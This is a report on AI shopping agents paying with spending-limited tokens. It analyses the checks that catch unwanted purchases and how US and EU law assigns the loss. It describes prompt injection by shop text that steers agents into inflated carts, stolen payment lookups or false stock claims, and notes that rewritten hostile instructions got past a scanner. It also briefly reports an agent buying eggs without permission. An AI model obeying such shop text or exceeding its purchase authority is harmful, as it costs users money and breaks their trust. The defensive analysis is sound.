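Many users will take much longer to notice the problem than to block the token. Suppose an agent makes one unwanted purchase every hour from 9:00, and the user first checks their account at 17:30. By then the agent has made nine purchases, and whether the block takes a second or a minute hardly matters. An alert after the first purchase could let the user stop the other eight. AP2 recommends notifying users even when an agent shops unattended. But a hijacked agent might not send the notification, so the alert should come from the bank.

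## Which further checks catch what the limits miss?

The bad purchases that get past the limits on the shoe buyer's token look ordinary to a payment system. The agent might buy a $149 pair when an $89 pair would have done, pay $138 for a pair listed at $120, or order a British size. Catching these requires checking more than the merchant, the total and the date. The user can review the purchase before paying, or software can compare the cart with what the shop displayed. The network and the issuer can compare the payment with earlier ones. The agent's developer can separate the part of the agent that reads shops' text from the part that pays.

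### Asking the user before payment

A user's approval helps only if the user sees the real purchase. A deceived agent may describe a $149 pair as the cheapest one, and a hijacked agent may describe it however the attacker wants. A trusted surface avoids part of this problem because the language model doesn't control the screen. The program that draws it can take the shop and the total from the payment record rather than from the agent's summary.

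One example is Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill describes how Link's wallet for agents worked at launch. The user first connected the agent to the wallet. To buy something, the agent sent Link a spend request with some context about the purchase, and Link notified the user. The user had to approve the request on Link's website or in its app before the agent got a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token, which could carry limits on the amount, currency and merchant.

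Every request needed this review at launch, but Stripe already planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could pay without asking. Mastercard's virtual card for agents has let cardholders skip the review since September 2026.

Review works well against a hijacked agent. Suppose the user has approved a $139 pair of shoes and the attacker then requests $149 for another. The user gets a second notification, on a phone the attacker doesn't control, and can refuse without knowing anything about shoes because they never asked for that pair. They can also refuse the second order if an agent mistakenly orders the first pair twice.

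User approval works less well against a deceived agent, because the agent supplies the context. Link can limit the card to the approved amount, but it cannot check whether the cheaper pair is really out of stock. A user who asked for an American 10.5 may also approve "black running shoes, 10.5, $139" without realizing that the shop uses British sizes. To prevent this, the approval screen would need to show the shop's own description, including "UK 10.5", next to the original request.

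### Approving without reading

People who see many harmless prompts may start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't put on his shopping list, even though he had checked out the cart himself. This is only one case, and Smith may have been in a hurry, but it shows that a person can approve a purchase even when the error is visible in the cart.

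Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their defense, described below, depends on users not approving requests automatically. Their experiments involved no people, so the results measure how often the software would ask for approval, not how often a person would refuse. If a check flags every bad purchase but only half of the users notice the problem, it stops half of the bad purchases.

The number of harmless prompts probably affects how closely people read each one. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases, two of which are bad. A user who reviews them all sees 49 good purchases for every bad one. If software could flag ten for review, including both bad ones, the user would see only four good purchases for every bad one and might read each prompt more carefully.

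American Banker's *Agentic payments' Field of Dreams moment* cites a survey in which only 6% of respondents would trust AI to buy something automatically without checking in first. Shoppers' stated preference for being asked doesn't show whether they read the prompt.

People's caution may also fade. Mastercard's Fourez expects people to gain confidence through use and perhaps give agents more authority after repeated successful purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). A good record is some evidence that an agent makes few honest mistakes, but a short record is weak evidence. After 20 purchases without a problem, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If all 20 shops were honest, the record also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a dishonest one.

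### Comparing the cart with the listing

Software can compare every cart with the shop's listing without getting tired. Louck and colleagues built a defense for AP2 that does this, called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). When a shop displays its products, the shopping agent saves each product's identifier, price and currency. The shop can change its listing later, but the saved copy stays the same. A-VIP then accepts a cart only if it meets four conditions:

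- Every line matches a product and price in the saved listing.
- The quantity is no higher than the user's signed request allows.
- The currency matches the one displayed.
- The total equals the sum of the lines.

A-VIP also checks that the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product. This protects a buyer without a payee allow-list, because the software can find the right payee from the listing. Further checks reject reused mandates, overlong validity windows and a second signed cart under the same approval.

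These checks use only comparisons and sums, so a shop can't get around them by rewording its descriptions. Together they rejected all seven kinds of corrupted cart in the tests. They also catch some problems that an amount ceiling misses. The comparison with the listing catches an extra item even if it costs nothing, because the shop never displayed it. In the shoe purchase, it would catch the bottle of shoe cleaner, and the pair listed at $120 but priced at $138 in the cart.

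Checking one cart takes about 0.04 milliseconds and doesn't require a language model. Louck and colleagues report no false alarms, largely because of the design, since honest carts in their tests match their listings. False alarms may be more common with real shops. A-VIP accepts tax and shipping as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user's request authorized them. If a shop first mentions shipping at checkout, A-VIP could reject an honest cart for the $142 pair with $8 shipping and $12 tax.

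The defense also assumes that the shopping agent saves the listing accurately. If ordinary program code saves it, misleading text can't change the copy. But an attacker who has hijacked the whole agent could save a false listing and then build a cart to match.

A-VIP handles the theft of other customers' card labels separately. In the sample version of AP2, the agent tells the wallet whose payment methods to use, so hostile text can supply a stranger's email address. Under A-VIP, the agent sends only a session number. The wallet identifies the customer from the login and returns a single-use token for one cart and one merchant. The request has no field for naming a customer, so hostile text can't make the agent name someone else. This change is harder to introduce than the cart checks because wallets and merchants' payment companies both have to modify their systems. The rollout plan also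 requires merchants to pass an onboarding step, which Louck and colleagues had set out to avoid.

### Why A-VIP doesn't rely on reading the shop's text

A-VIP scans merchants' descriptions for instructions, but only as a secondary check. The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary carts. It wrongly blocked 12% of 50 deliberately difficult texts, such as long return policies and instructions for developers (95% interval: 5.6% to 23.8%).

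An attacker who can test against the scanner can often get past it. Louck and colleagues had two language models rewrite hostile instructions, trying again whenever the scanner caught one. The rewritten versions got past it for 79% of the instructions to tamper with a cart and 17% of those to look up another customer's payment methods. A false claim about stock is even harder to catch, because it contains no instruction for the scanner to detect.

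Another part of A-VIP compares the meaning of the request with the contents of the cart. This works poorly for a request such as "running shoes", because it names a category and doesn't closely resemble any particular product. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks also rejects many legitimate carts. In a test with a $139.99 product and a $150 ceiling, this part's price check accepted a 10% increase, to about $154, because it allows some room for rounding. The comparison with the saved listing has no such tolerance.

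### A price rule for carts that match the listing

None of the cart checks can catch an agent that a false claim has steered to a more expensive product, because the cart still matches the listing. All 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind passed. The 95% interval for the rejection rate is 0% to 5.3%, but more tests would hardly change the result.

Louck and colleagues therefore added a price rule. The software finds the cheapest product in the catalog that fits the requested category and the user's firm requirements. If the cart contains something more expensive, the user has to confirm it. The rule doesn't check whether the shop lied. At the shop with pairs at $89 and $149, the user would have to confirm the $149 pair whatever the reason for choosing it.

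| Carts | Number | Carts that led to a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a false claim | 68 | 68 |
| Honest premium purchase, no stated budget | 16 | 16 |
| Honest premium purchase, stated budget | 8 | 0 |

The rule flagged all 68 steered carts because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. A shop would avoid the prompt if it promoted its worst $89 pair of shoes over a better $89 pair, or if it sold the shoes and an unwanted accessory as a single product at the cheapest price.

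The 24 honest requests are a demanding test because the more expensive product was the right answer in each. A buyer who usually wants the cheapest match would see fewer prompts. But a buyer who often pays more for quality and never states a budget would have to confirm almost every purchase, which might lead to approval fatigue.

The software must also identify which products fit the request. If the shoe buyer wants "good ratings only" and the software doesn't check ratings, it may treat a $40 pair with terrible reviews as the cheapest match and ask about nearly every decent pair. If it excludes products based on the shop's description, a false claim could also remove the $89 pair from the comparison.

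### A generous budget turns the price rule off

According to Louck and colleagues, stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing the coverage of attacks. This can't be true of a budget as loose as the shoe buyer's.

The price rule uses only the cart price, the price of the cheapest match and the budget, so, like a signature check, it can't distinguish an honest choice of the $149 pair from a deceived one. It triggered no questions about the eight honest carts with a budget, so it would trigger none about a dishonest cart with the same prices and budget.

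Louck and colleagues are inconsistent about more expensive substitutes that fit a generous budget. When discussing AP2's limits, they rely on the confirmation rule to handle these substitutes, but the rule as they describe it requires no confirmation when a budget is stated. They report no attack carts with a stated budget, so their result of 68 out of 68 applies only to purchases without one.

A tight budget does stop the attack, but the amount ceiling would do that without A-VIP, so the price rule adds nothing.

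This matters particularly for agent-bound tokens because they usually have a spending limit. Visa, for example, requires a decline threshold. If software treated that threshold as a stated budget, the price rule would never trigger a question about a purchase that the threshold allowed.

A developer could fix this by requiring separate permission to pay more than necessary, even within the user's budget. For example, the agent could ask the buyer whenever a product costs at least $25 more than the cheapest match. The $149 pair would then trigger a prompt, but so would an honest recommendation of the same pair, and the buyer would lose much of the convenience of stating a budget. Firmer requirements could restore some of that convenience. If the buyer asks for a waterproof pair, the agent should compare prices against the cheapest waterproof pair rather than the cheapest pair of any kind.

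### Scoring the risk of a payment

Issuers and networks also estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. They combine many signals, such as the merchant, the amount and the card's recent use, into a risk score. The issuer can then approve a low-risk payment, decline a high-risk one, or ask the cardholder to confirm.

Visa and Mastercard have both extended this to AI agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 they had released products for managing agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents. On September 30, Mastercard added trust and intelligence services to Agent Pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026).

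Visa (2026) described several of its tools in June. One creates a *token assurance signal* for issuers from the way a token was set up and how its holder has used it since. Visa is also adding data to tokens about the type of transaction, where the token is in use and who is paying. A separate AI model, trained on billions of transactions, is supposed to detect more fraud while declining fewer honest payments. (Visa's Agent Score is easy to mistake for a risk score, but it rates how well agents can use a merchant's website.)

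Some checks apply before the agent buys anything. Visa's Torre says in PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop* that criminals had begun to exploit token creation, and that Visa now provides a risk score for this step. That could help against a fraudster who sets up an agent with somebody else's card. Visa also gives merchants an agent identity signal that they can add to their existing risk systems. The signal helps a shop tell a registered agent from an unknown program, but it doesn't show whether a registered agent has been deceived, because the agent's identity is still correct.

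Risk scoring should be most useful against theft and hijacking, which often change the pattern of spending. A token normally used to buy groceries once a week might suddenly be used to buy 67 pairs of shoes in an hour. A token the user set up yesterday has little history, so the score would have to rely more on the card, the agent and the merchant.

A single $149 purchase from an ordinary shoe shop gives the issuer little reason to be suspicious. The network might notice a pattern across customers, which none of the other checks can do. If agents from several companies suddenly start buying the most expensive pair at one shop, and many of the buyers complain, the network could investigate the shop. But a buyer who believes the cheaper pair was out of stock may keep the shoes and never complain, so the network would have no record that anything went wrong.

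Visa's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so we can't calculate how much these tools reduce losses. Bad purchases are probably rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could stop many more good payments than bad ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 agent payments are bad. A tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 80 bad payments and 999 good ones, or about twelve good payments for each bad one. If the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm flagged payments instead of declining them, the 999 false alarms become extra prompts.

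### Separating the part that reads from the part that pays

An ordinary shopping agent uses one language model both to read the shop's page and to decide what to do next, so a hostile instruction on the page can affect any action the agent can take. A developer can reduce this risk by splitting the agent in two.

For the shoe purchase, the first part would receive only the user's request. It plans the steps: search three approved shops, collect each pair's size, price and rating, choose a pair, and pay no more than $150. The second part reads the shops' pages and fills in the sizes, prices and ratings, but it can't call the wallet or add steps to the plan. Ordinary code passes the values between them. If a page contains an instruction to look up another customer's card, the second part may be misled by it but can't carry it out.

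CaMeL (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025) uses this kind of split, with one privileged part and one quarantined part. Louck and colleagues report that the split lowers performance on the agent's tasks by several points. That drop is modest for an agent that handles money, but the figure comes from an older system that wasn't designed for AP2, so it may differ for a shopping agent built on a current model.

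A divided shopping agent might lose some of its ability when a page calls for a step that the planning part didn't allow for. For example, a shop may require the buyer to choose a width before showing the price, or offer a discount code on the product page. A single agent can adapt as it reads, but the divided agent has to give up or ask the user, because the split is meant to stop it from following new directions from the page.

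The split protects much less against false claims. The planning part still depends on the reading part for information about which shoes are available. If the reading part is misled into reporting that the $89 pair is discontinued, the planning part buys the $149 pair, even though its plan is correct and no instruction has passed between the two parts.

The agent can reduce this risk by testing the claim instead of passing it on. It could try to put the $89 pair in the cart, or look for the same model at another shop. Claude Opus 5 did something similar, without a special design, when it checked availability with the merchant. A dishonest shop can respond by refusing to sell the cheaper pair, but a second shop's listing then becomes more useful because the first shop doesn't control it.

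Other designs check the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. MELON runs the model again and compares the outputs, which adds seconds of computing time. Task Shield has a model judge whether the action serves the user's task, at about $1 per thousand requests. Louck and colleagues consider checks like these too slow or expensive for a busy payment gateway. For the company that runs the agent, though, a tenth of a cent and a short wait seem reasonable before a $139 purchase. Without evidence that the shop's claim is false, however, the judging model may accept it for the same reason the agent did.

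### The remaining bad purchases for $150

The table shows how these checks apply to purchases that can stay within the shoe buyer's limits, assuming a $150 ceiling per payment, no payee allow-list and no cumulative budget.

| Bad purchase | Check most likely to catch it | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim steers the agent from the $89 pair to the $149 pair | A price rule that applies even within the budget, followed by the user's refusal | The rule treats $150 as permission, or the user approves without reading |
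| A pair listed at $120 costs $138 in the cart | Comparison with the saved listing | The agent's software saved the wrong price |
| The shop adds a bottle of shoe cleaner | Comparison with the saved listing | The shop displayed the shoes and cleaner as one product |
| The money goes to a company other than the shop | A-VIP's payee check | The shop itself is fake |
| The agent buys from a fake shop | A directory of verified merchants, or a risk score | The agent doesn't use the directory, and the shop is too new to look suspicious |
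| The agent orders a British 10.5 | The user's review | The screen shows only "10.5" |
| The agent orders two pairs at $70 each | A-VIP's quantity check | The signed request doesn't limit the quantity |
| The agent orders the same $139 pair twice | The check for a second cart under one approval | The agent gets a new approval for the second order |
| A hijacked agent sends a $149 pair to the attacker | The user's review on a trusted surface | The user expects shoes and the screen doesn't show the delivery address |
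| The agent chooses a $149 pair although an equally good one costs $89 | A price rule that applies even within the budget | The software doesn't recognize the cheaper pair as a match |

In both cases with the $149 and $89 pairs, the user makes the final decision, so what the approval screen shows matters. "Running shoes, $149, within your $150 limit" makes the purchase look fine. If the screen also showed that the same shop lists a black pair in size 10.5 for $89, the user could see the $60 difference without searching again and ask about the cheaper pair before paying.

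## Who bears the loss from a permitted but unwanted purchase?

If the shoe buyer's agent stays within its $150 limit but buys a $149 pair the buyer never wanted, the loss could fall on the buyer, the card issuer, the shop or the company that runs the agent. The law limits what the issuer can demand from the buyer, and the card networks' rules determine when the issuer can recover the money from the shop. The outcome depends largely on whether the buyer authorized the payment, and a payment that meets all of a token's limits usually looks authorized.

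### Credit cards: who had authority?

In the United States, Regulation Z limits how much credit cardholders owe for unauthorized use. The rule and its official comments appear in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50, or less if the thief obtained less before the issuer learned of the unauthorized use.

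The regulation leaves the meaning of authority to state and other law. Broadly, actual authority is what the cardholder has permitted, and implied authority covers whatever the permitted task reasonably requires. Apparent authority is what other people can reasonably believe the cardholder has permitted, based on the cardholder's own conduct. If a father lends his daughter his card for groceries and she also buys shoes, the shop may reasonably believe he permitted that too.

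In a case like this, the father has to pay. Under an official comment, a cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable even when that person exceeds the permission. The liability continues until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The $50 cap doesn't help the father, because it applies only to unauthorized use.

The comment gives a family member and a coworker as examples, not software. A bank could argue that the user authorized the agent's company, or that the agent is only a tool and the user made the purchase. Either way, the user pays. A user's lawyer might reply that giving an agent a $150 token differs from handing over a card, because the user granted a narrow permission and the network had the limits on record. That is a good argument if the agent spends $162 and nobody refuses the payment, but it helps little if the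 agent spends $149, which is within the limit.

### Debit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. In the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, it defines an unauthorized transfer as one made without *actual* authority and without benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or another means of access, unless the consumer has notified the bank. If that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable", according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. An agent that oversteps is therefore likely to cost a debit card user as much as a credit card user, even though the actual-authority test seems more generous than the credit card rule.

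Debit card users are worse off when a thief takes the money. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, they owe at most $50 if they report a theft within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if they report it later. Suppose a thief uses a reusable token for one $150 purchase every business day, and the user knows from the start but waits seven business days to report it. The user would owe $50 for the first two purchases and $750 for the next five, but the cap reduces the total to $500. To charge the user for the later purchases, the bank has to show that an earlier report would have prevented them. If the user doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no cap on what they owe for transfers after those 60 days.

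A credit card user might owe nothing for the same theft. Regulation Z doesn't let the issuer charge even $50 when a thief orders online using only the number and other details that appear on the card. A token with a cryptogram doesn't quite fit that example, so an issuer might still ask for the $50.

### What a call to the bank changes

As far as the issuer is concerned, an agent's authority ends when the cardholder notifies the issuer. Suppose a mistaken agent makes nine unwanted purchases of $150 each before the cardholder does so. The cardholder may have to pay for all nine, a total of $1,350. The issuer bears the loss from any later purchases, including those made because it was slow to block the token.

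Canceling through the agent's company may not have this effect. Under Regulation Z, notice counts once someone has taken steps that would ordinarily get the information to the issuer. Calling the issuer meets this test, but pressing a cancel button in a shopping app does so only if the company passes the message on. The user should therefore call the issuer even if the app shows that the agent has lost its access.

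For theft and other unauthorized use, the notice doesn't have to come from the cardholder. If a network discovered that an attacker had taken over an agent, it could send issuers a list of the affected cards, which would protect users who hadn't noticed anything. Under Regulation E, a bank may also count as notified once it knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorized transfer.

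### Consent in the European Union

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. Otherwise the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to cover up to €50 after a theft, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent.

The directive doesn't address whether signing a €150 limit counts as consent to whichever shoes an agent later picks. If the user's contract with the bank treats the signed limits as the agreed form of consent, a purchase within those limits is probably authorized, even if a shop deceived the agent.

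The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but it has a transition period, so the directive still governs payments in late 2026. The new regulation entitles customers to a refund if a fraudster deceives them by posing as their bank. That wouldn't cover a purchase an agent makes because a shop tells it a cheaper pair is out of stock.

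### Applying the American rules to four purchases

| What went wrong | Did the user authorize the payment? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief spends a stolen token | No | The issuer or the shop, apart from the user's limited share |
| An attacker hijacks the agent and orders shoes for themselves | Probably not, but the agent's signature suggests otherwise | The issuer or the shop, if the issuer accepts that an attacker was responsible |
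| A shop deceives the agent into buying a $149 pair | Probably yes | The user, unless they have a claim against the shop |
| The agent orders the wrong size | Probably yes | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |

In the hijacking, the attacker is neither the user nor anyone the user chose. Regulation Z also treats a transaction as unauthorized if someone initiates it through fraud. The law therefore seems to favor the user, but the payment record may not support the user's claim, because the request carries the agent's genuine signature.

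Before charging the cardholder, an issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation of the claim. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and checking whether the goods went to the cardholder's home. Shoes sent to a stranger's address would support the cardholder's claim. The delivery address can therefore serve as evidence after the purchase, even though none of the token's standard limits cover it.

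The manipulated agent is a harder case. The user allowed it to choose shoes for up to $150, it chose a pair for $149, and the shoes arrived. The comment on fraud seems to concern people who get hold of someone else's card, and this agent used the card with permission, though a lawyer could argue that the shop initiated the transaction through fraud by lying about the cheaper pair. If a human assistant fell for the same lie, the purchase would normally count as authorized and the buyer would have to pursue the shop. A court might treat an AI agent differently, because Regulation Z doesn't mention deceived software.

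When an agent makes a mistake, the user has fewer options because the shop has done nothing wrong. The user probably also bears the loss from the second of two identical $139 orders, since the agent appears to have exceeded its authority. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without permission when its user had asked only for the cheapest price. But the user had given it his logins, so a bank could still argue that he gave access to an agent that then exceeded its authority.

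Issuers can cover more losses than the law requires. In 2026, when American Express launched a set of tools for companies that build agents, it committed to covering agents' erroneous purchases, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* Such a promise matters most to someone whose agent ordered the wrong size, because the regulations offer that person little protection.

The user might also seek compensation from the agent's company, depending on its terms and state law. Digital Transactions reports that in a survey by the security company Darwinium, 39% of fraud and risk leaders held the AI provider responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong, while the rest were divided. Mike Lozanoff, who heads merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said in TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* that it isn't clear who has to fix a purchase the user never asked for.

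### Which disputes fit an agent's purchase?

A buyer can be entitled to a refund when an authorized purchase goes wrong. Card networks let the issuer reverse the payment through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the acquirer. The issuer has to give a reason, and the common reasons predate AI agents.

| Reason for the dispute | Agent purchases it fits | Agent purchases it doesn't fit |
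|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A thief spends a stolen token | The agent orders the wrong size |
| Goods not as described | The shop lists black shoes and sends brown ones | A deceived agent buys a $149 pair that matches its listing |
| Goods not received | A fake shop takes the money and sends nothing | The shoes arrive at an address the agent entered by mistake |
| Canceled or returned | The shop accepts the shoes back but withholds a refund it owes | The agent buys shoes in a final sale, and the buyer changes their mind |

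Visa had not published detailed guidance on disputes over agents' purchases when it introduced its protocol for recognizing trusted agents in October 2025. VentureBeat expected Visa's existing fraud protection and chargeback systems to apply. Rubail Birwadker, the Visa executive it interviewed, didn't explain how they would apply if an agent misunderstood its user or exceeded its authority.

Federal law also gives credit card users a right to dispute billing errors, independently of the networks' rules. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* lists among these errors delivery of goods different from those agreed, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. The buyer has 60 days from the statement to report an error and doesn't have to contact the shop first. While the issuer investigates, it can't try to collect the disputed amount. It can reject a claim that goods never arrived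 only if it reasonably concludes that the shop delivered or sent them as agreed.

The agent's order will usually define what the shop agreed to deliver. If the agent orders two pairs of shoes when the buyer wanted one, or a British 10.5 when the buyer wanted an American 10.5, the shop meets its side of the agreement by delivering what the agent ordered. The buyer has a better case if the listing said only "10.5" on a website for American customers, because the shop may have promised an American size. These rules also don't cover complaints about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted.

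The worst manipulation in the experiments by Louck and colleagues, in which a false claim leads the agent to pay an attacker's account, may therefore be the easiest to dispute. If no shoes arrive, the buyer can report that without having to prove what the agent read. But if the agent buys a real $149 pair after a false claim that the $89 pair is out of stock, the shoes match their description and the purchase fits none of the usual reasons for a dispute.

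Another part of Regulation Z might help with the $149 pair. If a shop won't resolve a dispute, the cardholder can raise many of the claims they have against the shop against the card issuer instead, and withhold what they still owe for the purchase. There are several conditions:

- The buyer must first have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the shop.
- The purchase must have cost more than $50.
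- The sale must have taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, unless the shop has certain ties to the issuer. State or other law determines where an online sale takes place.
- The claim can't be a tort, which is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract.

Courts often treat a seller's lie as a tort, so the buyer would have to base the claim on the contract, for example by arguing that the lie entitles them to undo the sale. The buyer would also have to discover the lie, which many never do. A buyer who has already paid the card bill has no payment left to withhold.

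### A signed record can help either side

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference in November. A signed mandate would give the bank a record of that permission. Mastercard argues in *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability no longer hold when an agent acts for a user.

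Mastercard presents Verifiable Intent partly as a way to settle disputes. Fourez argues that everyone needs "facts — not guesswork" when something goes wrong, and that a clear audit trail would let the parties resolve a dispute quickly and fairly. In the same announcement, Sanjay Saraf of Fiserv, a payment company, says the record will help merchants reduce fraud and "strengthen dispute outcomes".

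There is a reasonable case for keeping a record of what the user authorized. Without one, a buyer who regrets a purchase can falsely say that the agent acted alone, and an honest shop may lose both the goods and the money. A record can also protect an honest buyer. If the user signed a $150 limit and the shop charged $162, the record shows that somebody failed to enforce the limit. It might also narrow the agent's apparent authority, because a shop that has seen the limit can hardly claim it believed the agent could spend more.

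But when a shop manipulates the agent into a purchase within the limits, the same record supports the shop. An issuer that relied on it would see that the user allowed up to $150 and the agent spent $149, but would not see the false claim about the $89 pair.

The record can be even more misleading if the manipulation happens before the user signs. In the camera attack, the buyer asked to spend no more than $50 but signed an $80 ceiling. A court or bank would see from the mandate that the buyer agreed to $80. Without the mandate, it would at least have to weigh the buyer's account against the merchant's.

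Better records would reduce this problem. The agent's company could save the user's original words, for which Visa's purchase instruction already has an optional field. A saved request for "no more than $50" next to an $80 ceiling would show that something had gone wrong before the user signed. The company could also save the pages the agent read. If those pages showed the shop both advertising the $89 pair and telling the agent it was unavailable, the buyer would have evidence of the lie. Shoppers may not want anyone to store that much about their purchases, although selective disclosure could keep most of it private unless there was a dispute.

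The law also affects how much a record proves. Under the EU directive, a bank's record that somebody used a payment method isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment. A signature over specific limits is stronger evidence than a record of use, but a bank should still have to consider how the agent arrived at the purchase. The US requirement of a reasonable investigation supports the same conclusion, though the CFPB's examples don't include reviewing what a shop told an agent.

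### Banks are writing their own answers

Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents handle their money, PYMNTS reports in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Its new terms, which took effect on November 24, treat any instruction from an agent as directly authorized by the customer. They apply to online, mobile and business banking, services with about 70 million digital customers, according to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). Colliander reports in *Bankerna* (2026) that several other large American banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

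These terms concern agents that log in to bank accounts, not card tokens, but a bank could try similar wording in a card agreement. Under both regulations, that wording could lower a consumer's liability for a stolen token but not raise it above the legal limits. (For credit cards, companies with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.) The wording might matter more when an agent misuses permission it was actually given, because the law is less clear there.

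Other banks are restricting agents. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and JPMorgan Chase has said it will block them too, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting their access until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

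Regulators may not accept the banks' answers. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described reports that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair. Lawyers also expect the question to reach the courts. Financial services attorneys say in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection law.

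The banking industry also considers the law unsettled. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, named authorization and liability among the open questions when it released a white paper on agent payments. The paper warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly, according to Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*. The white paper also advises banks to expect calls from those customers. In Congress, Representative Bill Foster asked in June whether the law was certain enough about payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

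On September 22, 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping agents. According to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks wrote that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They also found that customers weren't sure whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help if something went wrong.

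The banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers. One would require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, so the issuer would at least know it may need to look beyond the cardholder's own actions. Another would make agents' decisions more transparent, which could help a buyer show that a shop had deceived the agent. The banks have a commercial interest in how people pay, but these proposals would also help their customers.

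They also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. A spending limit can't prevent this, because the price may be the same whichever method the agent uses. If the agent pays for the $149 shoes with a debit card instead of a credit card, the buyer loses the right under Regulation Z to withhold payment during a dispute with the shop.
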